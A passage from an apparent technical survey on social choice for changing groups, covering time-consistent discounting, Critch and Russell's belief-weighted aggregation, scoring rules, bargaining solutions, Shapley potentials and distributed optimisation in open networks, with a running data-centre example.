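The drawback of the repair is that the group on the first day decides how much play there will ever be, and the group on day 100 carries out that decision even if its members would now decide differently. Pitis considers giving each later period's preferences a positive weight. But over an infinite future, those weights have to shrink towards zero for the total to be finite, so the preferences from some initial stretch of periods still carry nearly all the weight.

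Treating all periods alike has a different drawback. In the example, the best unchanging policy is to work every day, which is worth 3.00 to the group on any day. Playing on only the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 and leave every later day's at 3.00, so strict equality between periods makes the first group worse off without benefiting anyone.

### Historical discounting

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the group gradually forgets its old weights. After each step, the new weight is

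η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (the weight the member would have if the group started afresh),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 1, this is the full repair, and if η is 0, the group starts afresh every day and procrastinates. The theorem leaves the group's own discount factor γ open, and Pitis calls the choice a normative question. One option is to use the highest factor among the members, which is 0.9 here. With η at 0.95, play's weight then falls from 1 to about 0.58 after one day and eventually settles at about 0.11, while work's stays at 1.

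He tests the formula on a case in which preferences actually change. Over the first ten steps, the desire to play now gives way to a more patient desire for an occasional day off. The table shows three of his results, with each plan's value as judged on the first day.

| η | What the group does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
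| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.90, the first day's group gives up only 3% of the value it could have had, and later groups still get their days off, but they wait longer for them as η increases. At 0.98, the group works for 50 steps before its next day off. The theory doesn't define how long is too long, so somebody has to choose η, just as somebody had to choose the original weights.

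### Present bias and dictatorship

Economists found the same difficulty earlier. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) describes a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They choose between 10 units of shared benefit today and 15 tomorrow by adding their utilities. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

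Jackson and Yariv prove that this pattern, called present bias, occurs in every weighted sum that gives positive weight to members with different discount factors, at least when the members value each period's benefits in the same way. The impatient members' share of the sum shrinks for more distant dates, so the further ahead the group looks, the more it behaves like its most patient member. An economist who fits a single discount factor to a population's average behaviour could therefore conclude that people are inconsistent when every one of them is consistent.

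Jackson and Yariv show that, under their definition of time consistency, a group can't avoid this problem by using something other than a weighted sum. If the group's utility function is time consistent and respects unanimous preferences, its discount factor must match some member's. If the members' discount factors also all differ, that member alone determines the group's preferences.

A group that uses a compromise discount factor can reject a proposal that all its members want. Suppose a group has two members, one who cares only about the first year (a discount factor of 0) and one who cares equally about all years (a factor of 1), and the group uses 0.5. A proposal would add 1 unit of benefit in the first year, remove 6 in the second and add 6 in the third. Each member would value the proposal at 1 unit, but the group would value it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and reject it.

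Majority voting doesn't help either. The data centre could rely on the member with the middle ideal to settle the question of hours, but it can't rely on the member with the middle discount factor in the same way. Jackson and Yariv add a third member with a discount factor of 0.5 and a second proposal, which adds 2 units in the first year, removes 6 in the second and adds 3 in the third. A majority then prefers the first proposal to no change, the second to the first, and no change to the second, so the votes form a cycle.

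### Whether the weights ought to shift

Pitis finds a time-consistent method, while Jackson and Yariv say that only dictatorship is time consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain how both can be right by separating three properties. Time consistency means the group sticks to its plan. Time invariance means it ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. Stationarity means that, on any given date, delaying two options equally doesn't change which one the group prefers. Any two of these properties imply the third.

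Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires stationarity and assumes time invariance. A group that gives up both can still keep to its plans, and Millner and Heal show that it does so exactly when each member's weight is multiplied each period by that member's discount factor, as in Pitis's repair. In the household, the weights after one day are 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. Taking 10 now is then worth 13 and taking 15 a day later is worth 13.35, the same values as the day before, so the couple wait as planned.

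Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors, and found that three quarters showed present bias and under 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that each subject made only one-off choices between fixed streams of benefits. To test whether people abandon their plans, an experimenter has to let time pass and ask them again. The experiment is strong evidence against stationarity, but it doesn't show whether the subjects would have stuck to their choices.

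Millner and Heal argue for shifting weights on grounds of fairness. In their example, Ada and Bertha, identical twins, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner returns and applies equal weights again, she will give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. A planner whose weights shift in line with the twins' discount factors leaves the money where it is. She behaves exactly as if she gave constant weights to each twin's lifetime utility, counted from the date of the inheritance.

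This makes the dictatorship of the first period seem less alarming. When the same people remain and their preferences are stable, the first period "dictates" only in the sense that an agreement binds those who made it, and Ada has already had her share. The complaint is much stronger in Pitis's other case, where preferences change and the old weights bind people to wishes they no longer have. Millner and Heal think time invariance may describe decisions better when successive generations make them, because each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh.

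### Members who expect different things to happen

Weights may also have to change when members disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

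If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow this policy. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, it can choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, so the other can expect at most 20.

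Critch and Russell's theorem says which policies are Pareto optimal when each principal judges by its own beliefs. For some starting weights, the agent must at every step choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

Here Pᵢ is the probability principal i's original beliefs gave to the agent's observations so far, given its actions, and Eᵢ is the utility principal i would now expect from the action. The effective weights are w₁P₁ and w₂P₂, so each changes in proportion to how well that principal predicted the observations.

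The proof uses an imaginary problem in which a hidden coin toss at the start selects one of the two principals. The selected principal's picture of the world is true, and its utility is the one to maximise. The starting weights are the odds of the coin. As evidence comes in, an agent that maximises expected utility in this problem updates its estimate of how the coin landed, and those estimates are the shifting weights. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the weights stay constant and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

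In the data centre, suppose only the residents, whose ideal is 0 hours, and the company, whose ideal is 10, are members, with equal weights. The company gives a dry summer a probability of 0.9 and the residents give it 0.3, though the weather doesn't affect either's costs. If the summer is dry, the company's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the residents' becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25, so the centre runs for 7.5 hours. If the summer is wet, the same calculation gives the company 0.125 and the residents 0.875, so the centre runs for 1.25 hours.

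With fixed equal weights, the centre would run for 5 hours and each side would have a squared loss of 25. Under the shifting weights, the company expects a loss of about 13 and the residents about 18, so both would sign an agreement to use them.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell) tests a simple agent of this kind on a grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, or about sixfold after eight moves, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. Under this rule, a member permanently loses all its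 weight if something happens that it considered impossible. This happened to the first principal when the agent ran in a world where moves could fail and its first move failed.

### Rewarding prediction with control

A member that forecast the weather well gets more of what it wants, even though good forecasters don't need it more than bad ones do. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits that this is a little counterintuitive but argues that it follows from Pareto optimality. Any other arrangement would leave both parties with less than they could expect by their own beliefs when they signed. This matters most when the alternative is no agreement at all. Critch's main concern is that two countries will fail to agree on how to share a powerful AI system and will instead race to build their own.

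The reply has force, but the gains both sides agree to are partly an illusion. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, so Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Splitting the cake produces 40. In the data centre, the two sides' costs add up to 62.5 after a dry summer and about 78 after a wet one, compared with 50 if the centre runs for 5 hours. Pitis similarly objects that the bargain is bad for the group when the agent has better information than its principals, and would rather they agree on common probabilities first. Critch and Russell do assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which makes the bet sincere but not a good use of the data centre.

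Desai and colleagues found that the losing principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from that principal's goal, and they note that the principal may then be tempted to stop cooperating. A conference reviewer of their paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also thought that members may be unable or unwilling to report their beliefs precisely enough.

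The problems Critch lists as unsolved include ensuring that parties report honestly and that each does at least as well as it would alone. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee the latter, because a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal. Prior consent therefore justifies the shifting weights only if the starting weights were acceptable too, and Critch's theorem, like Harsanyi's, takes the starting weights as given.

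### What stays fixed when the weights move

In Pitis's repair, a fixed formula changes the weights every day. Once the agent's description of its situation includes the running number for each member, one unchanging function can score every extended situation. Critch and Russell's agent also solves a single problem throughout. The imaginary coin is part of the state, and only the agent's estimate of the coin changes. Both groups therefore have a fixed ranking of complete plans as judged on the first day, even though the weights they apply to the remaining choices keep changing. Millner and Heal's planner also has such a ranking, given by constant weights on lifetime utility.

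Historical discounting keeps only the formula fixed. New preferences enter it at every step, so the ranking made on the first day gradually loses influence.

All of these methods require every member to be present on the first day, when the group sets the starting weights. A fourth member that joins the data centre in its fifth year has no running number, and multiplying the old members' weights by their discount factors won't produce one.

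## Rules that give one formula for any number of members

A late arrival at the data centre causes no difficulty if the group adds up its members' costs. The manager adds the new member's squared cost to the total and subtracts it if the member leaves. Many other formulas also accept any number of inputs, but some of them give results for different memberships that are inconsistent with each other. Since the 1970s, economists and mathematicians have studied this by setting conditions on how a rule's result for one set of members should relate to its result for another, and then working out which rules meet those conditions.

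### Why merging groups leads to adding scores

Suppose the data centre serves two districts, and the members of each vote by ranking the quieter fans, the heat pipe and the second power line. The table shows how many members submit each ranking.

| Ranking | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Fans, pipe, power line | 2 | 0 |
| Pipe, power line, fans | 2 | 0 |
| Power line, fans, pipe | 2 | 1 |
| Fans, power line, pipe | 0 | 2 |

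Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, all three options tie in the east with six points each. In the west, the fans win with five points, ahead of the power line with four and the pipe with none. If the districts merge, the fans, which were among the winners in both, win with 11 points, ahead of the power line with 10 and the pipe with 6.

Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups choose the same option, the merged group must choose it too. When there are ties, the merged group must choose exactly the options that both groups chose. Any rule that adds up scores satisfies this requirement, because an option with the highest total in each group still has the highest total when the groups' totals are added. Squared costs satisfy it for the same reason.

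The converse is less obvious. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule that ranks the options to be a "point system", in which each member gives a fixed number of points to its first choice, a fixed number to its second, and so on. In 1975, Peyton Young proved a version for rules that pick winners, which Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) restate in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. In this version, a rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it adds up points by position, assuming that the supply of potential members is unlimited and that the rule treats all members alike (anonymity), treats all options alike (neutrality) and is continuous. Continuity means that a large enough group gets one of its own choices whatever a small group wants, so the small group can at most break ties.

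The reasoning behind such results is geometric, and *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) explains it for a related theorem. If the rule treats members alike, only the number of members who submit each ranking matters. With three options there are six possible rankings, so a vote is a list of six numbers, or a point in six-dimensional space. By reinforcement, if the fans win at two points, they also win at the sum of the two, so they win everywhere on the line between them. The region where the fans win is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents, and so is the region where the pipe wins. Two convex regions that meet only at their edges have a flat boundary between them, and the equation of a flat boundary multiplies each of the six numbers by a constant and adds the results. Each constant is the number of points that the corresponding ranking gives the fans over the pipe.

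*Variable-population voting rules* (Pivato, 2013) allows a ballot to be anything, such as a ranking, a set of marks out of ten or an ideal number of hours. Pivato proves that a rule for anonymous ballots satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a "balance rule", which adds up each ballot's support for one option over another, pair by pair. If the rule also satisfies a form of neutrality, it must be a scoring rule. The scores can come from any system of quantities that one can add and put in order, not only ordinary numbers. In some of these systems, one unit of one kind outweighs any amount of another, so a group that ranks privacy above any amount of helpfulness could still use a scoring rule.

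None of these theorems determines how many points each place earns. A rule that gives one point for first place and none for any other also satisfies reinforcement, and it often picks a different winner from the Borda count. Reinforcement doesn't require equal votes either. Lederer notes that a rule can count some members' ballots twice and others' once, and violate only anonymity. The company could therefore keep a weight of 2, as long as that weight doesn't depend on who else is present.

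Weights that depend on the membership can move the decision away from an option that the group had chosen and a newcomer also wants. Suppose the data centre raised the residents' weight from 1 to 5 whenever a fourth member joined. In the earlier example, where the newcomer wanted 20 hours, this kept the optimum at 4 hours. If the newcomer instead wanted 4 hours, as the group had already chosen, the weighted mean would be 16/8 and the centre would run for only 2 hours.

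### What majority rule gives up

In the merged district, five of the nine members prefer the power line to the fans, and five prefer it to the pipe. The power line is therefore the pairwise winner, the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A rule that always chooses the pairwise winner when there is one can't satisfy reinforcement, although many people think a group should always choose that option.

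The two districts show why. The rule must choose the pairwise winner, which is the fans in the west and the power line in the merged district. In the east the majorities form a cycle, so the rule may choose any option. If it chooses the fans there, alone or in a tie, both districts choose the fans but the merged district does not. If it chooses something else in the east, swapping the options' names on the western ballots produces the same conflict.

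Small groups can avoid the problem. For three options, Brandt and colleagues show by computer search that the conflict occurs with eight members, and they construct an artificial rule that avoids it with up to seven. If the rule must also treat all members and all options alike, the conflict begins at five members. The data centre's three members could therefore have a majority rule that satisfies reinforcement, but an open group may not stay that small.

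Scoring rules have the opposite defect. Brandt and colleagues cite a seven-ballot example by Peter Fishburn. Three members rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, one ranks B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B. A beats both B and C head-to-head by four votes to three. But A and B each have three first places, and B has three second places to A's two, so every scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for third elects B.

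Rules that follow pairwise majorities can also leave members worse off for taking part. Duncan Black proposed choosing the pairwise winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Suppose eight members vote under this rule: four rank pipe, fans, power line; three rank fans, power line, pipe; and one ranks power line, pipe, fans. The pipe beats the fans by five to three but ties with the power line, so there is no pairwise winner, and the fans win with 10 Borda points to the pipe's 9. If a ninth member joins and ranks fans, pipe, power line, the pipe beats both other options by five to four and wins, so the ninth member would have got its first choice by staying away.

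This is the no-show paradox, and the example follows a general pattern. Suppose option y beats x by more votes than any option beats y. New members who rank x first and y second then join one at a time until just before x catches up with y. If x won at the start and joining never hurts a newcomer, x should still win. But every new ballot puts y above all the other options, so by the end y is the pairwise winner. So a rule that always picks pairwise winners and never penalises a newcomer can't have chosen x at the start.

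With three options, a rule can satisfy this restriction. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, avoids the paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that no such rule exists for four or more options. His proof used 25 voters, and later work showed that the minimum is 12. A scoring rule avoids the paradox because a ballot never gives an option more points than it gives one ranked higher.

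A member would need to know nearly all the other ballots to benefit from the paradox, so few will stay away on purpose. The unfairness is a stronger objection. A newcomer to the data centre could vote honestly and then learn that it would have got the result it wanted if it had not joined.

### Kemeny's method

Kemeny's rule reconciles reinforcement with pairwise majorities by choosing a full ranking instead of a single winner. For each pair of options in a proposed ranking, the rule adds 1 point for every member who agrees with the order and subtracts 1 for every member who disagrees. The rule chooses the ranking with the highest total, which has the pairwise winner at the top if there is one.

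In the east, the three rankings in the cycle tie with a score of 2. In the west, the best ranking is fans, power line, pipe, with a score of 7. The districts share a top option, fans, but no best ranking, so reinforcement, applied to rankings, does not restrict the merged vote. That vote produces power line, fans, pipe. If the districts had shared a best ranking, the merged district would have chosen it, because ranking scores add up across groups as option scores do.

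This solves the problem for a group that needs the whole ranking, such as one deciding the order in which to carry out all three improvements. If the group can fund only one, its members care about the top place, and the fans still lose the top place despite being a possible winner in both districts. Moulin's theorem also applies to the top place when there are four or more options. Lederer adds that computing Kemeny's ranking is intractable in general. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and no known method is fast in every large case.

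### Dividing gains as members leave or arrive

A bargaining rule sets how much each member gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose the residents and the company disagree about two hours each night. A quiet hour is worth 1 to the residents, a running hour is worth 1 to the company, and neither gains anything without an agreement. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the members' gains. With q quiet hours, the product is q(2 − q), which is highest when each side gets one hour.

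With a product, unlike a sum, the group doesn't need an exchange rate between profit and sleep. If the company reports its gains in cents instead of euros, every option's product is multiplied by 100, so the best option stays the same. The group still needs to know what each member would have without an agreement.

Lensberg (1988), in *Stability and the Nash solution*, proved that the Nash solution is the only one that is Pareto optimal, treats members alike, ignores the units in which members report their gains, and is stable. Stability means that if some members leave with what the agreement gave them and the rest apply the rule again to what is left, each remaining member gets the same gain as before. The Nash solution is stable because a departed member's gain becomes a constant factor in the product, which doesn't affect which option is best. Taking logarithms turns the product into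 a sum, so this is another rule that adds up one score per member.

Most economists now call this condition consistency, according to Thomson's *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (2020). Thomson notes that the theorem needs at least three potential members, because the condition rules out almost nothing with fewer. If one of two members leaves, the other has nobody to bargain with.

Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, started instead from the arrival of new members. His condition, population monotonicity, applies when a newcomer has a claim on the same opportunities as everyone else. If supporting the newcomer requires sacrifices, everyone should contribute. Thomson and Lensberg's chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) describes this as solidarity, because no existing member may gain from an arrival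 while others lose. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, continuity, equal treatment and indifference to units. It gives every member the same fraction of the most that member could gain.

The two demands conflict when a hospital next door joins the bargaining over the two hours. The hospital assigns a value of 1 to a quiet hour, and the same quiet hour benefits both it and the residents.

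| Situation | Rule | Residents | Company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital joins | Either | 1 | 1 | – |
| After it joins | Nash | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| After it joins | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After it leaves with one guaranteed quiet hour | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Under the Nash solution, the product becomes q²(2 − q), which is highest at 4/3 quiet hours. The residents gain from the hospital's arrival and the company loses, so the solution violates population monotonicity. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each member could gain at most 2 and gets half of that, so nobody loses. But if the hospital then leaves with a guarantee of its one quiet hour, the company can gain at most 1, while the residents can still gain 2. The solution gives both the same fraction of their maximum, so the residents get 4/3 and the company gets 2/3. The company loses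 a third of its gain even though the hospital took only what the agreement gave it, so the solution violates stability.

Only the Nash solution meets both stability and Lensberg's other conditions, and it fails population monotonicity, so no rule can meet all of these requirements. One compromise is to give up indifference to units and give all members equal gains. This rule would choose one hour each in every row of the table. *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution*, another chapter of the same book, shows that equal gains is the only rule that meets population monotonicity and a slightly different list of conditions. But to equalise gains, the group needs a common unit for them, which again requires an exchange rate between profit and sleep.

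Population monotonicity is persuasive when a newcomer competes with everyone for the same supply, but less so when the newcomer sides with an existing member. In the original data centre, the fourth member's arrival cut the company's cost from 36 to 4 and raised the residents' cost from 16 to 64. A group that adds up its members' objectives should expect such a shift when a larger share of its members wants long hours.

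### One function over every membership

Money is easier to divide than quiet, because members can transfer it. Suppose the AI company can earn 10 million euros a year by itself and a heating utility can earn 20 million. Together they can earn 50 million, because the company's waste heat warms the utility's customers. That is not enough to pay each member the full amount its presence adds, since the company adds 50 − 20 = 30 million and the utility adds 50 − 10 = 40 million, for a total of 70 million.

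Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, solve this by replacing joint earnings with another function, called the potential. It assigns a number P to every possible membership, with 0 for an empty one. Each member's payoff is the amount by which P would fall if that member left, and the payoffs must add up exactly to the members' joint earnings. They prove that only one function does this for every membership. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives a formula for computing it:

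P(N) = [v(N) + the sum of P(N without i) over all members i] / n

Here v(N) is what the n members of N can earn together. The potential is 10 for the company alone and 20 for the utility alone. For the two together, it is (50 + 20 + 10)/2 = 40. The company's payoff is 40 − 20 = 20 and the utility's is 40 − 10 = 30, which add up to the 50 they can earn together.

These payoffs are the Shapley values, each of which is the average amount a member adds across all the orders in which the members could arrive. The company adds 10 if it arrives first and 30 if it arrives second, so its average is 20.

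Now suppose a greenhouse joins. It earns nothing without the company's heat, and adds 10 million to any group that includes the company.

| Members | Joint earnings | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 10 |
| Utility | 20 | 20 |
| Greenhouse | 0 | 0 |
| Company and utility | 50 | 40 |
| Company and greenhouse | 20 | 15 |
| Utility and greenhouse | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 60 | 45 |

The company's payoff is now 45 − 20 = 25, the utility's is 45 − 15 = 30 and the greenhouse's is 45 − 40 = 5. A single function covers every arrival and departure. The greenhouse's arrival didn't change the earlier entries, so if the greenhouse closes, the payoffs return to 20 and 30.

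The Shapley value also has a consistency property like Lensberg's. If the others pay the greenhouse its 5 and divide the rest by the same method, the company still gets 25 and the utility 30. But this assumes that they keep the benefit of the greenhouse's business after paying it. Lensberg's condition likewise assumes that the hospital still gets its quiet hour after it leaves the negotiation. Both conditions describe a member that receives its agreed share and leaves while the agreement remains in force. If a member withdraws its contribution, what the others have to divide changes.

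The potential resembles a global objective in that it assigns one number to the group as a whole, but it scores memberships instead of the group's options. It can tell the company and the utility how to share 50 million, while the decision to use the waste heat depends on the joint earnings. (It also differs from the potential in "potential games", which tracks what actors gain by changing their own actions.)

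It is unique only because payoffs must add up to exactly the joint earnings. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, show that various other solutions have potentials without this requirement. The payoffs of 30 and 40, which add up to more than the joint earnings, are an example, with the joint earnings as the potential.

If members can't transfer their gains like money, the method needs weights again. All members' payoffs come from the same function, so the method compares their utilities, as Hart notes. Each set of weights gives a different potential. One can look for weights such that, when each member's gain is divided by its weight, the same payoffs are both equal and largest in total. This gives the Harsanyi value, but the weights depend on the bargaining problem and may change with the membership.

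Computing the potential for all members also requires knowing what every smaller group could earn, and 20 members can form more than a million groups. Most of those groups will never exist, so someone would have to estimate their earnings.

### What the formulas take as given

A group that adopts one of these formulas has a fixed rule, but its ranking of options still changes with its members, as the data centre's did. Reinforcement restricts the merged result only when the separate groups already agree on something, so it doesn't apply when a newcomer who wants 20 hours joins a group that chose 4.

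The formulas also depend on somebody knowing who the members are. A scoring rule counts every ballot, so a company that registers a subsidiary as a second member doubles the points it can award.

The voting theorems assume the options stay the same when the membership changes, but newcomers often bring new options, as the greenhouse did. If the options can vary too, reinforcement conflicts with composition-consistency, which roughly requires that near-copies of an option don't affect which of the distinct options wins. *Consistency of scoring rules* finds that some weaker versions of this condition are compatible with reinforcement. One of these versions, combined with a monotonicity requirement, leaves only plurality rule, which counts just the first choice on each ballot.

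Finally, the voting and bargaining rules take the membership as given and choose the best option for it. They don't compare one membership with another, and comparing the best totals can give different answers depending on how members are scored. The data centre's lowest possible total cost is 56 with the original three members and 2 after the company leaves, so the total is better without the company. If each member's score is instead 100 minus its cost, the best total is higher with the company (244) than without it (198), although no decision about hours within either membership changes.

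## Optimisation algorithms for networks whose agents join and leave

The manager of the data centre can compute the best hours because every member reports its ideal to one office. Many networks have no such office. Each agent, such as a sensor, robot or phone, knows only its own cost function and exchanges messages with a few neighbours. The agents look for the option with the lowest total cost by making many small adjustments, and some may leave before the rest have finished.

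A well-designed algorithm converges to the optimum if the network's agents stay the same, but it may never converge if agents join and leave. Engineers of open networks therefore have to decide what the agents should aim for and how to judge whether they are doing well.

### Objectives from inside and outside the network

*Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Monnoyer de Galland de Carnières, 2022) distinguishes intrinsic objectives, which depend on the agents now present, from external ones, which exist independently of them. Suppose four agents hold the numbers 1, 5, 7 and 9 and want to find the largest number in the network, which is an intrinsic objective. Whenever two agents meet, both adopt the larger of their two numbers, so they soon all have 9. If the agent that brought the 9 leaves, the right answer becomes 7, but the others keep 9 because the method never lowers an agent's number. If the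 agents instead want to estimate the largest number that any agent could ever bring, which is an external objective, keeping the 9 helps them because it is still evidence after that agent has left.

An external objective, such as the purpose of an air-defence network, can stay the same whoever is present. The data centre's objective is intrinsic and depends on who is present, so its members need a way to discard old information, such as giving each piece a limited lifespan. However, Monnoyer de Galland de Carnières reports that simple corrections for outdated information tend to give worse answers than no correction while the membership is still changing, even though they guarantee the right answer if it stops changing.

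### The instantaneous and the running objective

Hsieh and colleagues remark that an open system in general has no constant objective. They give no theorem to support this, but they describe two substitutes for a constant objective.

The instantaneous objective is the average cost function of the agents present at time t:

f_t(x) = (1/m_t) × the sum of f_i(x) over all agents i in N_t

Here m_t is the number of agents present. The running objective is the average over all periods up to T, and it counts each agent once for every period in which the agent was present:

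F_T(x) = (1/M_T) × the sum of f_i(x) over all periods t up to T and all agents i in N_t

M_T is the total number of these appearances.

Suppose the data centre's three members, with ideals of 0, 2 and 10 hours, run it together for ten days. The company then leaves, and the other two continue for ten more days. The instantaneous optimum is 4 hours for the first ten days and 1 hour afterwards. For the running objective, the residents and the council have each been present for 20 days and the company for 10, which makes 50 member-days. The running optimum after day 20 is therefore

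(20 × 0 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 10)/50 = 2.8 hours.

The running objective is thus a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, where each member's weight is the time it has been present. The company's influence fades slowly. After 100 days without it, the running optimum is still about 1.4 hours, and it takes 435 days to come within 0.1 hours of 1 hour. If all three members had been together for 100 days instead of 10, this would take ten times as long.

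A manager who must pick one number for all 20 days does best with 2.8 hours, although it was not the best choice on any single day. Hsieh and colleagues use the best constant choice in hindsight as their benchmark. Their running loss is the average cost that the agents actually incurred minus the average cost of that choice. The company's costs count only on the days when it was a member. It affects the benchmark for day 15 only because the benchmark has to be the same every day.

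A manager who always ran the centre for 2.8 hours would have a running loss of zero. Yet on day 20 the cost to the two remaining members would be 8.48, when it could have been 2. This is a good reason to prefer the instantaneous objective, and Hsieh and colleagues say that the agents now present are usually the ones we care about. They analyse the running loss instead because the instantaneous objective can change abruptly from one period to the next, which makes it hard to prove anything about it.

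Monnoyer de Galland, Vizuete and colleagues (2022), in *Random Coordinate Descent for Resource Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, object to any measure that adds up errors from the first period onwards, since a replaced agent takes its past information with it. They want the agents to stay as close as possible to the current optimum. Whether this aim is sensible depends on how fast the members change compared with how fast the network can respond. The table gives the data centre's total cost over 20 days if the manager gets the first day right.

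| Daily hours | Company leaves after day 10 | Company present every other day |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2.8 | 688 | 688 |
| The previous day's optimum | 598 | 1,003 |
| The same day's optimum | 580 | 580 |

A manager who reacts one day late does much better than the constant choice when the company leaves once. If the company comes and goes daily, that manager is always wrong and would do better to stop reacting. The running optimum is 2.8 in both cases because the company is present for ten days in each.

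### Adding up slopes

The algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues, DAERON (Dual Averaging for Open Network), needs only the slope of each agent's cost function, meaning how fast the cost rises or falls as the agent's choice changes. All agents begin from a common starting point. In each period:

1. Each agent present computes the slope of its own cost at its current choice.
2. It sends this slope to the others, who may receive it late.
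3. Each agent adds up all the slopes it has computed or received so far, including those of agents that have since left.
4. It multiplies the sum by a small step size and subtracts the result from the starting point. If this gives a forbidden value, the agent takes the nearest permitted one.

A newcomer copies the record of slopes from an agent that was already there.

Suppose the data centre starts at 4 hours with a step size of 0.05 and no delays. The slope of a squared cost is twice the distance from the ideal, so the residents' slope is 8, the council's is 4 and the company's is −12. These add up to zero, so the centre stays at 4 hours. When the company leaves, the remaining slopes add up to 12, so the next choice is 4 − 0.05 × 12 = 3.4 hours. The next is 2.92 hours, and later choices approach 1 hour.

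The company's old slopes remain in the sum. But with a constant step size and no delays or forbidden values, subtracting the whole sum from the starting point is the same as subtracting only the latest slopes from the current choice. The method therefore follows the instantaneous optimum, even though the theorem about it concerns the running loss. With a suitable step size, the theorem gives

running loss ≤ (q/m̄) × 2rG√(3τ + 1)/√T.

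T is the number of periods, r is the distance from the starting point to the running optimum, G is the steepest slope any agent's cost function can have, and τ is the longest delay. Running the network four times as long halves the bound.

The factor q/m̄ measures how much a fluctuating membership worsens the bound. Here m̄ is the average number of agents present, and q is the quadratic mean of that number, the square root of the average of its squares. If the number of agents never changes, q equals m̄ and the factor is 1. In the data centre, with three members for ten days and two for the next ten, the factor worsens the bound by only 2%. In a network with one agent on 99 days and 100 agents on the hundredth, the factor is about 5, so the network needs about 25 times as many periods to get the same bound.

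This factor depends on how many agents are present, not on which ones. A network could replace most of its agents every day without penalty, provided that the number stayed constant and information still reached everyone in time. This is because the agents are judged against the best constant choice, which serves them badly when the membership changes a lot and so is an easier standard to meet.

Information doesn't always reach everyone in time. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of agents standing in a line, with a new one joining at the end in every period. The delays then grow without limit, and the theorem doesn't apply. The delays stay bounded if the network has long enough stable periods and if the number of agents joining and leaving at each change is less than the smallest number whose removal would disconnect the network. Some slopes may still be lost when an agent leaves before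 passing them on. The analysis then treats that agent as absent in the periods of the lost slopes.

The step size in the theorem also depends on T and q, which nobody in a changing network knows in advance. Hsieh and colleagues describe alternatives that use, for instance, a shared clock and an estimate of the largest number of agents, and give a bound of the same order. The theorem's step size shrinks as T grows, so a network set up for a longer run adapts more slowly to each departure.

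In a simulation, 64 agents tried to fit one model to data that differed between them and included many corrupted values. Half the agents were active at first, and every 20 steps each agent had a 5% chance of joining or leaving. The gap between the agents' choices and the current optimum jumped when membership changed, then shrank again. The DAERON algorithm came much closer to the optimum than a simpler method in which pairs of agents average their choices and each agent then takes a gradient step on its own objective.

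### How far one replacement can move the optimum

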